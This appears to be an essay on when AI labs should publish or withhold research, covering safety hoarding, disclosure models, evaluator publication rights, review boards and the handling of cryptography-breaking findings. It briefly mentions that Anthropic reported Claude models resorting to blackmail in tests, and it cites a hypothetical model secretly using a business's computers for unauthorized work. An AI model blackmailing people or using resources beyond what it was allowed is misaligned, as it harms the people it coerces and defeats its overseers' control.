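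The result changes if a lab in second or third place makes the discovery, because the leader then loses the 19 days. It also changes if ideas build on each other. A rival that hasn't found the first idea may be unable to look for the second, so a lab that withholds a long series of related findings could gain a lead much longer than the delay on any one of them. The steady lag of open models suggests this hasn't happened on a large scale yet, at least among released models.

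If every lab keeps its findings secret, progress may slow because each lab has to use compute to repeat experiments that others have already run, including failed ones. Epoch AI found that experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI labs, and that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on them than on final training runs. Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest provides similar evidence on a much smaller scale, since the group with hidden code had the lower top score.

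Someone who wants to slow the field would have to withhold an idea without using it to build more capable models, as MIRI and Conjecture set out to do with some of their work. Even then, the delay lasts only until another lab finds the idea. If nothing leaks, the delay averages 4.8 months with five rivals close behind, and 24 months with a single rival who would need that long to find it. Withholding is therefore most worthwhile for ideas that few others are pursuing. A small group may have trouble recognizing those ideas because it can't see what the large labs have found and kept to themselves.

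## What is lost when findings are withheld?

A lab that withholds a finding from reckless or malicious people also withholds it from people who would have used it to prevent harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to compare the two effects. They were responding to the argument over GPT-2's staged release, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. People who find a flaw in software usually warn the company that makes it, give it time to write a fix, and then publish. Salesforce's chief scientist used the comparison with computer security to defend releasing his company's language model at once. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was a poor guide to AI research because many of the possible harms have no quick fix.

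### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing a dangerous finding makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered it themselves, or to those who lack the skill or money to use it. It mostly helps the attackers in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Defenders benefit if the finding is new to them, they have the resources to respond, and there is a working fix they can get to everyone at a reasonable cost.

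Shevlane and Dafoe don't use formulas, but a simplified version of their argument fits on one line. Let q be the share of the possible harm that would happen even if nobody published, because attackers would find the idea anyway. Let f be the share that defenders could prevent after publication. The harm is q without publication and 1 − f with it, so publishing reduces harm when:

q + f > 1

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that criminals have a 30% chance of finding themselves. If the researcher published the details, an automatic update would protect 95% of users before anyone could exploit the flaw. Publishing would therefore cut the expected harm from 30% of the maximum to 5%.

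Shevlane and Dafoe deal mainly with deliberate misuse, but they suggest in an appendix that similar reasoning applies to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks. Someone worried about acceleration could apply it to developers who use the Chinchilla ratio of training text to model size to build more capable models before anyone knows how to make them safe, even though these developers aren't attackers in the usual sense. Rival labs might well have found the ratio themselves, so q could be 0.8. But nobody can send out an update that protects the world from more efficient training, so f is close to zero. The sum is about 0.8, and publishing raises the harm from 80% of the maximum to nearly all of it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the answers can differ even when the capability-relevant idea is the one that others are more likely to rediscover.

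| Question | A browser flaw | The Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm with it? | Criminals | Developers who build more capable models before they can make them safe |
| Would they find it anyway? | Quite possibly, since flaws are common and often easy to find | Probably, if they can afford hundreds of training runs |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes working code | Only with a lot of computing power |
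| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, the browser company can often write a fix within weeks | Only a little, for example by training better models for safety experiments |
| Can a fix reach everyone? | Yes, through automatic updates | No fix exists |

Some flaws outside AI are just as hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only full remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to change. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognize each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

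They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. They argued that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, but should still consider how likely attackers are to make the discovery themselves. This distinction is hard to apply to the Chinchilla ratio, because the labs most likely to rediscover it were also the ones most likely to publish it or use it to speed up their own work.

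Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison covers only security. It leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which they said could outweigh the added risk of misuse. They also noted that openness lets outsiders see some of what labs are working on, which outsiders need to hold them accountable.

### Unchecked errors and repeated work

Outsiders caught the faulty formula in the Chinchilla paper because they could recover the data from a published chart. If DeepMind had kept the paper private, only its own staff could have found the mistake.

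Errors matter more when a lab uses a result to argue that its model is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe an "evidential inversion," in which labs tend to give the least evidence for the claims with the most serious consequences. A lab might report that outside testers found its model gave no significant help with biological weapons, but withhold the test procedure and its reasons for choosing the threshold for significant help. Readers then can't tell whether the result is reassuring or the test was just easy to pass. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that reported differences in how well attacks work on various models often come from how teams measured them.

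The main example in Vishwarupe and colleagues' position paper is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside groups including UK AISI tested the model. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. Their ratings of how reproducible each kind of claim is, from "high" to "near zero," are judgments rather than measurements.

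Secrecy also makes labs repeat each other's work. Some repetition is useful, as *On closed-door AI safety research* acknowledges, because a second experiment can confirm or contradict the first. But this only works if someone compares the results. If two labs secretly run the same experiment and get opposite answers, neither will know that one of them is wrong.

Researchers outside the labs have to choose projects without knowing what the labs have already tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, protected and tested, especially models that companies use only internally. Companies do sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, according to the report.

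Outsiders may soon know even less about what AI labs are developing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews that asked AI researchers whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 20% expected a public release and half expected labs to keep such models internal, which one researcher called "a big risk factor, because there's just less information." Interviewees also gave reasons why news would still get out, including leaks, commercial pressure and a culture of boasting about new abilities.

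### Why a lab might hoard safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several reasons a lab's leaders might engage in safety hoarding, keeping safety research private for the company's own gain:

- Business customers want reliable models, so a method that makes a model more reliable is a selling point that rivals could copy.
- If governments tighten the rules, the lab that can already comply will have an advantage.
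- If a safety method is too expensive to use, publishing it invites people to ask why the lab doesn't use it.
- A paper that describes a danger without a solution makes the lab look bad.

The argument about customers is weaker for catastrophic risks. One reader of the essay pointed out that a catastrophe would affect everyone, whichever company they bought from, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that slightly reduces the risk. Labs could still want to withhold methods that prevent both everyday failures and catastrophes. For example, a business would pay for a model that doesn't secretly use its computers for unauthorized work, and such behavior could also be an early sign of something much more dangerous.

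Publishing bad news can hurt a lab's reputation. When Anthropic reported that its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, one reader saw many news articles vilifying Claude and thought Anthropic was being punished because it was the only company to publish such research openly.

Current and former staff say that labs leave safety work unpublished, but they disagree about why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published" and that it should do more to get it out. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extinction risks. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. A former OpenAI policy researcher said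 it had become much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

Two senior people at Anthropic gave a more favorable account of their company. One said in late 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, although it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's likely usefulness against the work of writing it.

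Most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that researchers may not consider worth a paper. Publishing an early result could cause a false alarm, and publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help criminals. Some researchers worry that future models will learn to misbehave from training on papers that predict misbehavior.

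None of these accounts identifies a safety method that a lab deliberately kept from its rivals. There is better evidence that labs suppress embarrassing results. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked papers that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. The essay proposes comparing how many safety papers and other papers each lab publishes over time. If only safety papers fell sharply, that would be suspicious, although the lab could also be doing less safety research.

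### Self-driving car companies and their crash data

The best-documented case of something like safety hoarding comes from companies that make self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organizations in 2023. The interviewees all worked with data on crashes and near-crashes, which engineers use to make the cars safer.

The interviewees agreed that sharing this data would be useful. One described autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that "just collect the same data over and over." But most were unwilling to make their own company's data public, because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and feared the data would reveal how their companies designed and trained their systems. None reported using outside safety data to design cars. In Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how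 they could*, Sandhaus said he had expected the companies to have much more in common.

Companies often give privacy as a reason for not sharing such data, but the interviewees didn't consider it a serious obstacle, since most of their companies already blurred the faces of people in the street. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be a distraction or an excuse. They also found that companies already had ways to reduce the cost of storing and handling the data.

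AI labs have similar motives, and their safety research can also reveal how they train their models. But a car company generally has to show that its vehicles are safe before it can put them on the road, which makes safety knowledge especially valuable. AI labs have faced fewer such requirements, so they may have gained less from hoarding it so far, though stricter regulation could change that. An AI safety method is also easier to share than millions of hours of video. The study is small, and Sandhaus and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that the motive exists but not how common it is.

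### When safety or trade secrets become an excuse

A lab can have both a good and a bad reason to withhold the same document. A report on how the lab's safeguards performed in testing might help an attacker, but it might also show that the safeguards are poor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to share such results if they point to weak safety practices. The lab can truthfully say that publishing would create a security risk, and outsiders can't tell whether that was its main reason.

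The dispute over outside evaluators involves the same problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside the labs might take secrets to a rival. They were discussing whether to have staff watch these evaluators and whether to bar them from working at two labs at once.

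Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over outside evaluators' reports, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the article didn't describe all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

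The companies' concern is reasonable, since an evaluator could learn something very valuable to a competitor. One measure they discussed, barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, makes leaks less likely without affecting what evaluators can say about the model. Another, a right to approve reports, can also prevent leaks, but it lets a company remove a finding that is merely embarrassing. Someone with experience of the labs told Reuters that the information they consider most secret can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. OpenAI's rule at least lets readers know when a lot is missing, though they can't judge whether it was a trade secret. Stricter control may not be necessary. According to Stan, the terms of a contract that Reuters saw let evaluators publish confidential details without the consent of the labs using it.

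Employees can face restrictions that have even less to do with secrets. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that staff at Google DeepMind were asking the company to remove a non-disparagement clause from their contracts, which barred them from criticizing the company even after they left. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said the public deserved to know about possible harms and often had no other way of finding out.

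Google told the newspaper that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause after employees left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* adds that the company had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones. An employee replied that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people."

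The same week, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees, as Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, had already publicly criticized Google's contracts with Israel and the US military. She had been prepared to lose her job, but considered the risk of a Google lawsuit a different matter.

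Liguori's criticism concerned who Google sells to, and none of these reports mentions a particular safety finding that the clause kept private, so they are weak evidence of safety hoarding. But the clause could discourage people from speaking even when they had no secrets to reveal, so Google can't justify it as protection for trade secrets or against misuse. Google's promise also covers only former employees, so current employees who criticize the company may still worry about their jobs.

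### Who gains and who loses?

| Group | What it may gain when a large lab withholds findings | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | A longer lead and less embarrassment | Criticism from outside, and researchers who want to publish |
| Other large labs | Little, unless they also have secrets to protect | Time spent finding the same ideas, and safety methods they could have used |
| Small labs | A chance to get credit by publishing the idea first | Code and models they can't afford to recreate |
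| Academics | The same chance, if they have enough computing power | The ability to check results and choose useful projects |
| The public | Some protection from misuse, and perhaps more time to prepare | Safer products, and evidence about whether to trust them |

How much each group loses depends on what the lab withholds. Shevlane and Dafoe write that a new insight is most useful to highly capable groups that hadn't quite reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups most, because experts can write their own from the paper. Model weights are most valuable to people who can't afford to train a model. The estimates for GPT-3's training code fit this pattern. Publishing a paper without the code or weights, which is the most common compromise, therefore hurts small labs and academics most.

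Large labs might each be better off if they all shared their safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition could push labs into a race to the bottom, and that working together on safety research is one way to avoid it. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members exchange some of this information, but a lab that is ahead on safety has less to gain from a general exchange.

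The public loses most when a company hides a danger rather than a method. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of General Motors, which knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. The company recalled the cars ten years later and eventually paid compensation for 399 claims, including 124 deaths. Drivers could have had the switch replaced if they had known about the fault, and competitors could have gained little from the information.

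### Can labs withhold only what is dangerous?

Supporters of restriction can reply that labs don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could hold back the few findings that are truly dangerous and release the rest, which would avoid most of the costs. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a version of this for papers at the NeurIPS conference that claim a model is safe:

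- **Public:** By default, authors release enough for anyone to repeat the test.
- **Controlled:** If that would be dangerous, authors show the evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for any cuts.
- **Restricted:** If even a confidential review is impossible, authors can mention the result but can't use it to claim that the model is safe enough to release.

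The rule for restricted evidence gives labs a reason to disclose more, because secrecy weakens the claims they can make. The panel could also tell authors to publish evidence that isn't sensitive, which would make it harder to use safety as a pretext for withholding it. But a conference can apply these rules only to papers that researchers submit. A lab could make the same claim on its own website, and the panel would never see findings that the lab chose not to write up.

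Selective withholding works well for a jailbreak. The lab can publish how often the attack succeeded, give the exact prompts to people who need them to build defenses, and release the prompts once they no longer work. Controlled-access repositories already do something similar for biology. Withholding the Chinchilla ratio would also have done fairly little harm to safety research, since the ratio is mainly useful for training models more efficiently. But academics and small labs would have wasted more computing power, and outsiders couldn't have corrected the formula.

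The reply is weakest for research that improves both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example, but there may be many others. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* believed that much of the labs' safety work concerns scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. The reader thought this work was so useful for capabilities that labs probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. A lab that sincerely followed a selective withholding policy might then keep much of its most important safety research private.

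Reviewers' mistakes also keep harmless findings from being published. Suppose a lab writes 100 safety papers a year, and 10 of them would speed up AI development enough to justify withholding them. Its reviewers catch 9 of the 10, but also block 20% of the 90 harmless papers. The lab still publishes 72 harmless papers, which preserves 80% of their value if they are equally useful. But 18 of the 27 papers it withholds are harmless. If the reviewers also want to protect the company's reputation and block half of the harmless papers, 45 of the 54 withheld papers are harmless.

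| Reviewers | Harmful papers withheld | Harmless papers withheld | Harmless papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but imperfect | 9 of 10 | 18 | 72 |
| Also protecting the company's reputation | 9 of 10 | 45 | 45 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that selective withholding can avoid most of the harm only if reviewers rarely block a paper for the wrong reason. An independent review board might do better than a company's own managers if it could see the blocked papers. Outsiders who knew only that the lab had withheld 54 papers couldn't tell whether its research was unusually dangerous or its reviewers were protecting the company.

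## Who should decide how a finding is shared, and how?

Letting authors decide alone how to share a finding is risky. They need publications, which gives them a reason to publish, and they can't undo publication if it was a mistake. When several teams have the same finding, any one of them can release it, even if the others choose to withhold it. Leaving the decision to a company's reviewers has a different problem, since they may block papers to protect the company's reputation.

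### Decisions that can't be reversed

A lab can release a withheld finding later, but it can't take back a published one. Wasil and colleagues add that trying to hide a finding after publication might make matters worse. They think labs should give this difference some weight when they are very unsure what effects a paper will have.

Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time to learn more or to prepare. Suppose a lab sees a 70% chance that publishing a finding would do 50 units of good and a 30% chance that it would do 100 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 5. Suppose also that waiting six months would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If the lab could find out in that time whether publishing would do good or harm, and published only if it would do good, the expected value of waiting would be 0.7 × 45, or 31.5. If it learned nothing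 and published anyway, the expected value would be only 1.5.

Authors can't always reverse a decision to wait, because another team may publish first and take priority. A withheld paper may also remain unpublished because nobody looks at it again. To prevent this, Partnership on AI suggests that researchers announce a release date in advance, set a date for reconsidering, or name an event that will trigger publication, such as another group coming close to the same result.

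### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five teams have the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

If five teams make the same finding and each can publish it, the least cautious team decides for all five. Wasil and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, a term from a 2016 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. The physicist Leo Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when one team in Paris refused to withhold its work on chain reactions and ended the physicists' agreement not to publish on the subject.

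| Teams with the finding | Chance that someone publishes, if each has a 10% chance of error | If each has a 2% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

If the five teams voted and followed the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 41% to 0.9%. Giving every team a veto would reduce it further, but would also block more safe findings. If each team also had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe finding dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

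AI labs would have trouble holding such a vote, because they would first have to tell each other what they had found. A team that can't consult the others can instead require stronger evidence of safety than it would if it were alone. The 41% figure assumes that the teams make unrelated mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed argument, the chance that someone published could be as low as 10%, but a vote wouldn't help in that case.

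Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to companies. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI were careful, the other 10% might be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system. Publishing ideas that could make AI more capable would therefore help the careless groups most. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that this argument for secrecy depends on the leading labs being fairly responsible. If they aren't, secrecy leaves more power with irresponsible companies.

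### Six possible deciders

| Decider | What they know | Conflict of interest | How they can reward caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The method in detail, but often little about its wider risks | Needs publications | Can do very little alone |
| Lab | The method, its commercial value and related secret work | Wants to protect its lead and reputation | Pay, promotion and internal recognition |
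| Review board | Whatever the lab shows it, plus its members' expertise | Small if members are independent, larger if they are staff | A certificate or a reference, if employers respect it |
| Funder | The research plan, but often not the result | May want visible results for its money | Grants that don't require publication |
| Conference | Only what authors submit | Wants important papers | Acceptance and awards |
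| Government | Secret intelligence, and perhaps work from several labs | May want to use the finding or help its own companies | Contracts and legal protection |

The author and the lab know the most about a finding, but they also have the most to gain from a particular decision. Partnership on AI notes that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. It suggests that a pool of outside experts, including security specialists and social scientists, advise on difficult cases under strict nondisclosure agreements. Researchers who followed the advice might receive a certificate, a modest reward that they could show an employer.

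Funders and conferences can punish caution without meaning to. In one of Partnership on AI's hypothetical scenarios, a team realizes halfway through a project that publishing parts of it would be risky, but its grant requires full publication. In another, a conference requires authors to release all their data and rejects a paper because the team thought doing so would be irresponsible. Funders and conferences could allow exceptions and have someone else check whether the reason is genuine, so they wouldn't need to judge every finding themselves.

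Governments may know about threats that researchers can't see. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a large role in the government's voluntary program for testing AI models, and its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An executive order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, describes this power and argues for openness on the grounds that future researchers benefit from open findings.

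The NSA has a conflict of interest of its own, because it both breaks and protects codes. If a lab reported a weakness in encryption to the NSA, the agency could have reason to keep it secret for longer than public safety required. The agency also has little to offer a junior researcher who needs a publication.

No single decision-maker does well on all three criteria. A sensible arrangement would have authors flag risky findings and a board with some outside members decide the difficult cases. The lab would reward anyone who had to delay publication, and funders and conferences would make sure they didn't lose a grant or a conference place because of the delay. Governments would be most useful where a finding threatens national security and officials can help fix the problem.

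### Reviews that change nothing

Partnership on AI has published six recommendations for responsible publication, addressed to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It included all three groups because a careful organization acting alone may achieve little. For example, if a company delayed a system to develop safeguards, a competitor could still launch a similar one without them. Partnership on AI has explored ideas such as a self-assessment guide for researchers, internal reviews before publication, and a discussion of possible harms in papers and grant applications.

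Wasil and colleagues propose that each company building advanced AI have a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from its safety and security teams. The company would also use a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing research or sharing a model. Safety and security staff should be better than a product manager at spotting dangers, and have less reason to care about a product launch. But they still work for the company and may own its stock.

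Both the board and the questionnaire could become formalities. According to Partnership on AI, an internal review can increase public trust, reassure employees and show regulators that a company has been careful. A company could get much of that benefit from a review that never changed a decision. Researchers may also learn which answers on the questionnaire get a paper approved quickly.

Reviewing every paper in full can take a lot of time. Suppose a lab produces 300 papers a year and three reviewers spend four hours each on every one. That would take 3,600 hours a year, about the work of two full-time employees. If authors first filled in a 15-minute form and only 10% of papers needed a full review, the total would fall to 435 hours. Partnership on AI recommends this kind of quick screening, partly because researchers may avoid a review that is too burdensome.

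But the shorter process depends on the form, and the people filling it in want to publish. If they wrongly answered "no" for a quarter of the risky papers, the board would never see those papers. Specific questions would help, because an author can more easily say "no" when asked whether a paper might be harmful than when asked whether any method in it reduces training costs, and by how much. The board could also read a random sample of the papers that authors marked as safe.

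A company could show that its board was actually reviewing papers by reporting how many it had delayed or changed and how many it had later released. The board should also have a deadline, after which a paper is released unless someone gives a reason to hold it. Otherwise, a busy board can block a paper just by not reviewing it.

### Deciding not to do the work

A researcher can also avoid the problem by not looking for a dangerous result, since nobody can leak or steal a finding that doesn't exist. A researcher who drops a project in its first week loses much less than one who withholds a finished paper. But people know least about a project's risks at the start, and someone else may do the work anyway.

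On November 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and private messages. Leading cryptographers had been worried since October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

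Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet." Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that OpenAI limited its work on breaking encryption to people who needed to know about it, but didn't stop the work entirely. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that OpenAI declined to comment.

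On the day the report came out, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, one of the areas Chen had told OpenAI's staff to avoid. The results came from unreleased Claude models. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and 21 cryptographers who reviewed the work agreed. Both companies' decisions may have been reasonable, but the episode shows that one lab's restraint does little to limit another. OpenAI's instruction to staff also doesn't apply to outsiders, who can run some of the company's released models on their own computers.

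The companies had more serious findings that they did not publish. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said none of them posed an immediate threat or affected the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

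A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this kind of work, although it was unclear whether all of them did. At least three companies, including Google, had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei compared the NSA's broader oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime," but thought the handling of the encryption problem was smart.

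The NSA disputed the story in a statement quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, and denied that it was holding back technological progress in general. It said it was working with the labs to protect their models, research and staff from foreign intelligence services. In the quoted statement, it didn't say whether anyone had asked for a pause on cryptography.

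Anthropic and OpenAI argue that they need to look for weaknesses so that defenders have time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to do the research if a lab can keep the results safe. If the lab's security is poor, the research could give an adversary something it wouldn't have found for years.

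Banks and websites can move to the newer standards without knowing how an attack on the old ones works. Their need to move is therefore a weaker argument for publishing the methods than for issuing a warning, and the two companies are keeping their methods private. But even a warning without details can do harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

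The researchers have received little public credit so far. The joint statement doesn't name them, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell who found what first. A dated private record would at least let the researchers prove their claims later.

Capability-relevant ideas are harder to handle this way. Partnership on AI notes that it's often unclear whom an AI researcher should warn. The obvious people to contact about a cheaper way to train models are the ones who would use it. Researchers can't always avoid such ideas by choosing a different project, because safety work may also lead to them.

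### A trick that cuts training costs by 8%

Imagine an interpretability team at a large AI lab, studying what happens inside models. The team notices that some parts of a model stop changing early in training. If the lab stops updating those parts, it can train an equally good model for 8% less. The junior author, who did most of the experiments, earns $200,000 a year and will be looking for a new job in 12 months.

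The trick would save $8 million on a $100 million training run, but only $80,000 on a $1 million run. If better methods normally halved the cost of training every year, an 8% saving would be worth about six weeks of progress. That is far less than the Chinchilla ratio was worth, but ten such tricks together would cut costs by 57%. A lab that published each one because it was small could therefore end up giving away a lot.

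With **open publication**, the junior author would have a paper to show employers and might get more citations for the trick than for the interpretability research. Everyone would learn the trick, and the largest labs would save the most money. The case for publishing would be stronger if other teams were likely to find the trick soon or if it stopped working on large models, and weaker if the saving grew with model size.

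A six-month **embargo** would still let the paper appear before the junior author applied for jobs. Until then, only colleagues would know the trick. If rivals took an average of two years to publish the same finding, the author would have a 22% chance of losing priority during the embargo. An embargo would be a poor choice if the job search started in three months or the field were moving faster, and hard to justify if nobody planned to use the six months.

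If the team put the trick in a **dated private record**, the junior author would have proof of the date but no paper to show, and could mention the record to employers only if the lab agreed. Nobody outside the lab would learn the trick from the record. The record would be a better choice if academics were working on similar methods, since the team could reveal it when the academics published. If only secretive labs were likely to find the trick, the record might stay closed for years.

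Sharing the finding privately with ten trusted safety researchers could bring the junior author useful criticism and a few good references. But if each of the ten had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 10%. That seems a large risk to take just to tell them about a modest saving that few of them need. Sharing would make more sense if the trick halved the cost of their experiments, or if they could check whether it made models less safe.

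A **prize** would bring the junior author money and, if the sponsor announced the winner, some public recognition. Judges could test the trick by training models with and without it, but they would then know how it worked. The lab could easily afford $42,000 a year, the earlier example's price for a complete publishing ban, and keeping one finding unpublished should cost less. A prize would be more attractive if the sponsor didn't train large models itself. It should reward a trick the team had already found, because an open contest would encourage other people to look for more.

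The choice also depends on whether the lab plans to use the trick. If it does, secrecy mainly protects its lead over competitors, and it should pay the author as it would for any other trade secret. The manager whose budget would shrink by $8 million shouldn't decide whether to call the secrecy a safety measure.

If possible, the team should publish the interpretability research now without the trick, which it should keep in a dated private record and review after a year. It would have to check that readers couldn't easily work out the trick from what it publishes. In one of Partnership on AI's scenarios, a student reconstructs a dangerous system from the parts its developers had considered safe to publish.

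If the team can't separate the interpretability results from the cost-saving trick, it should probably publish the whole paper. Rivals would gain about six weeks of progress, but withholding the paper would deprive safety researchers of the interpretability results and leave the junior author without a publication. If the trick cut costs by 50%, rivals would gain a year of progress under the same assumption. The team would then have a much better reason to withhold the paper, and the lab would need to offer the junior author much more than a dated record.
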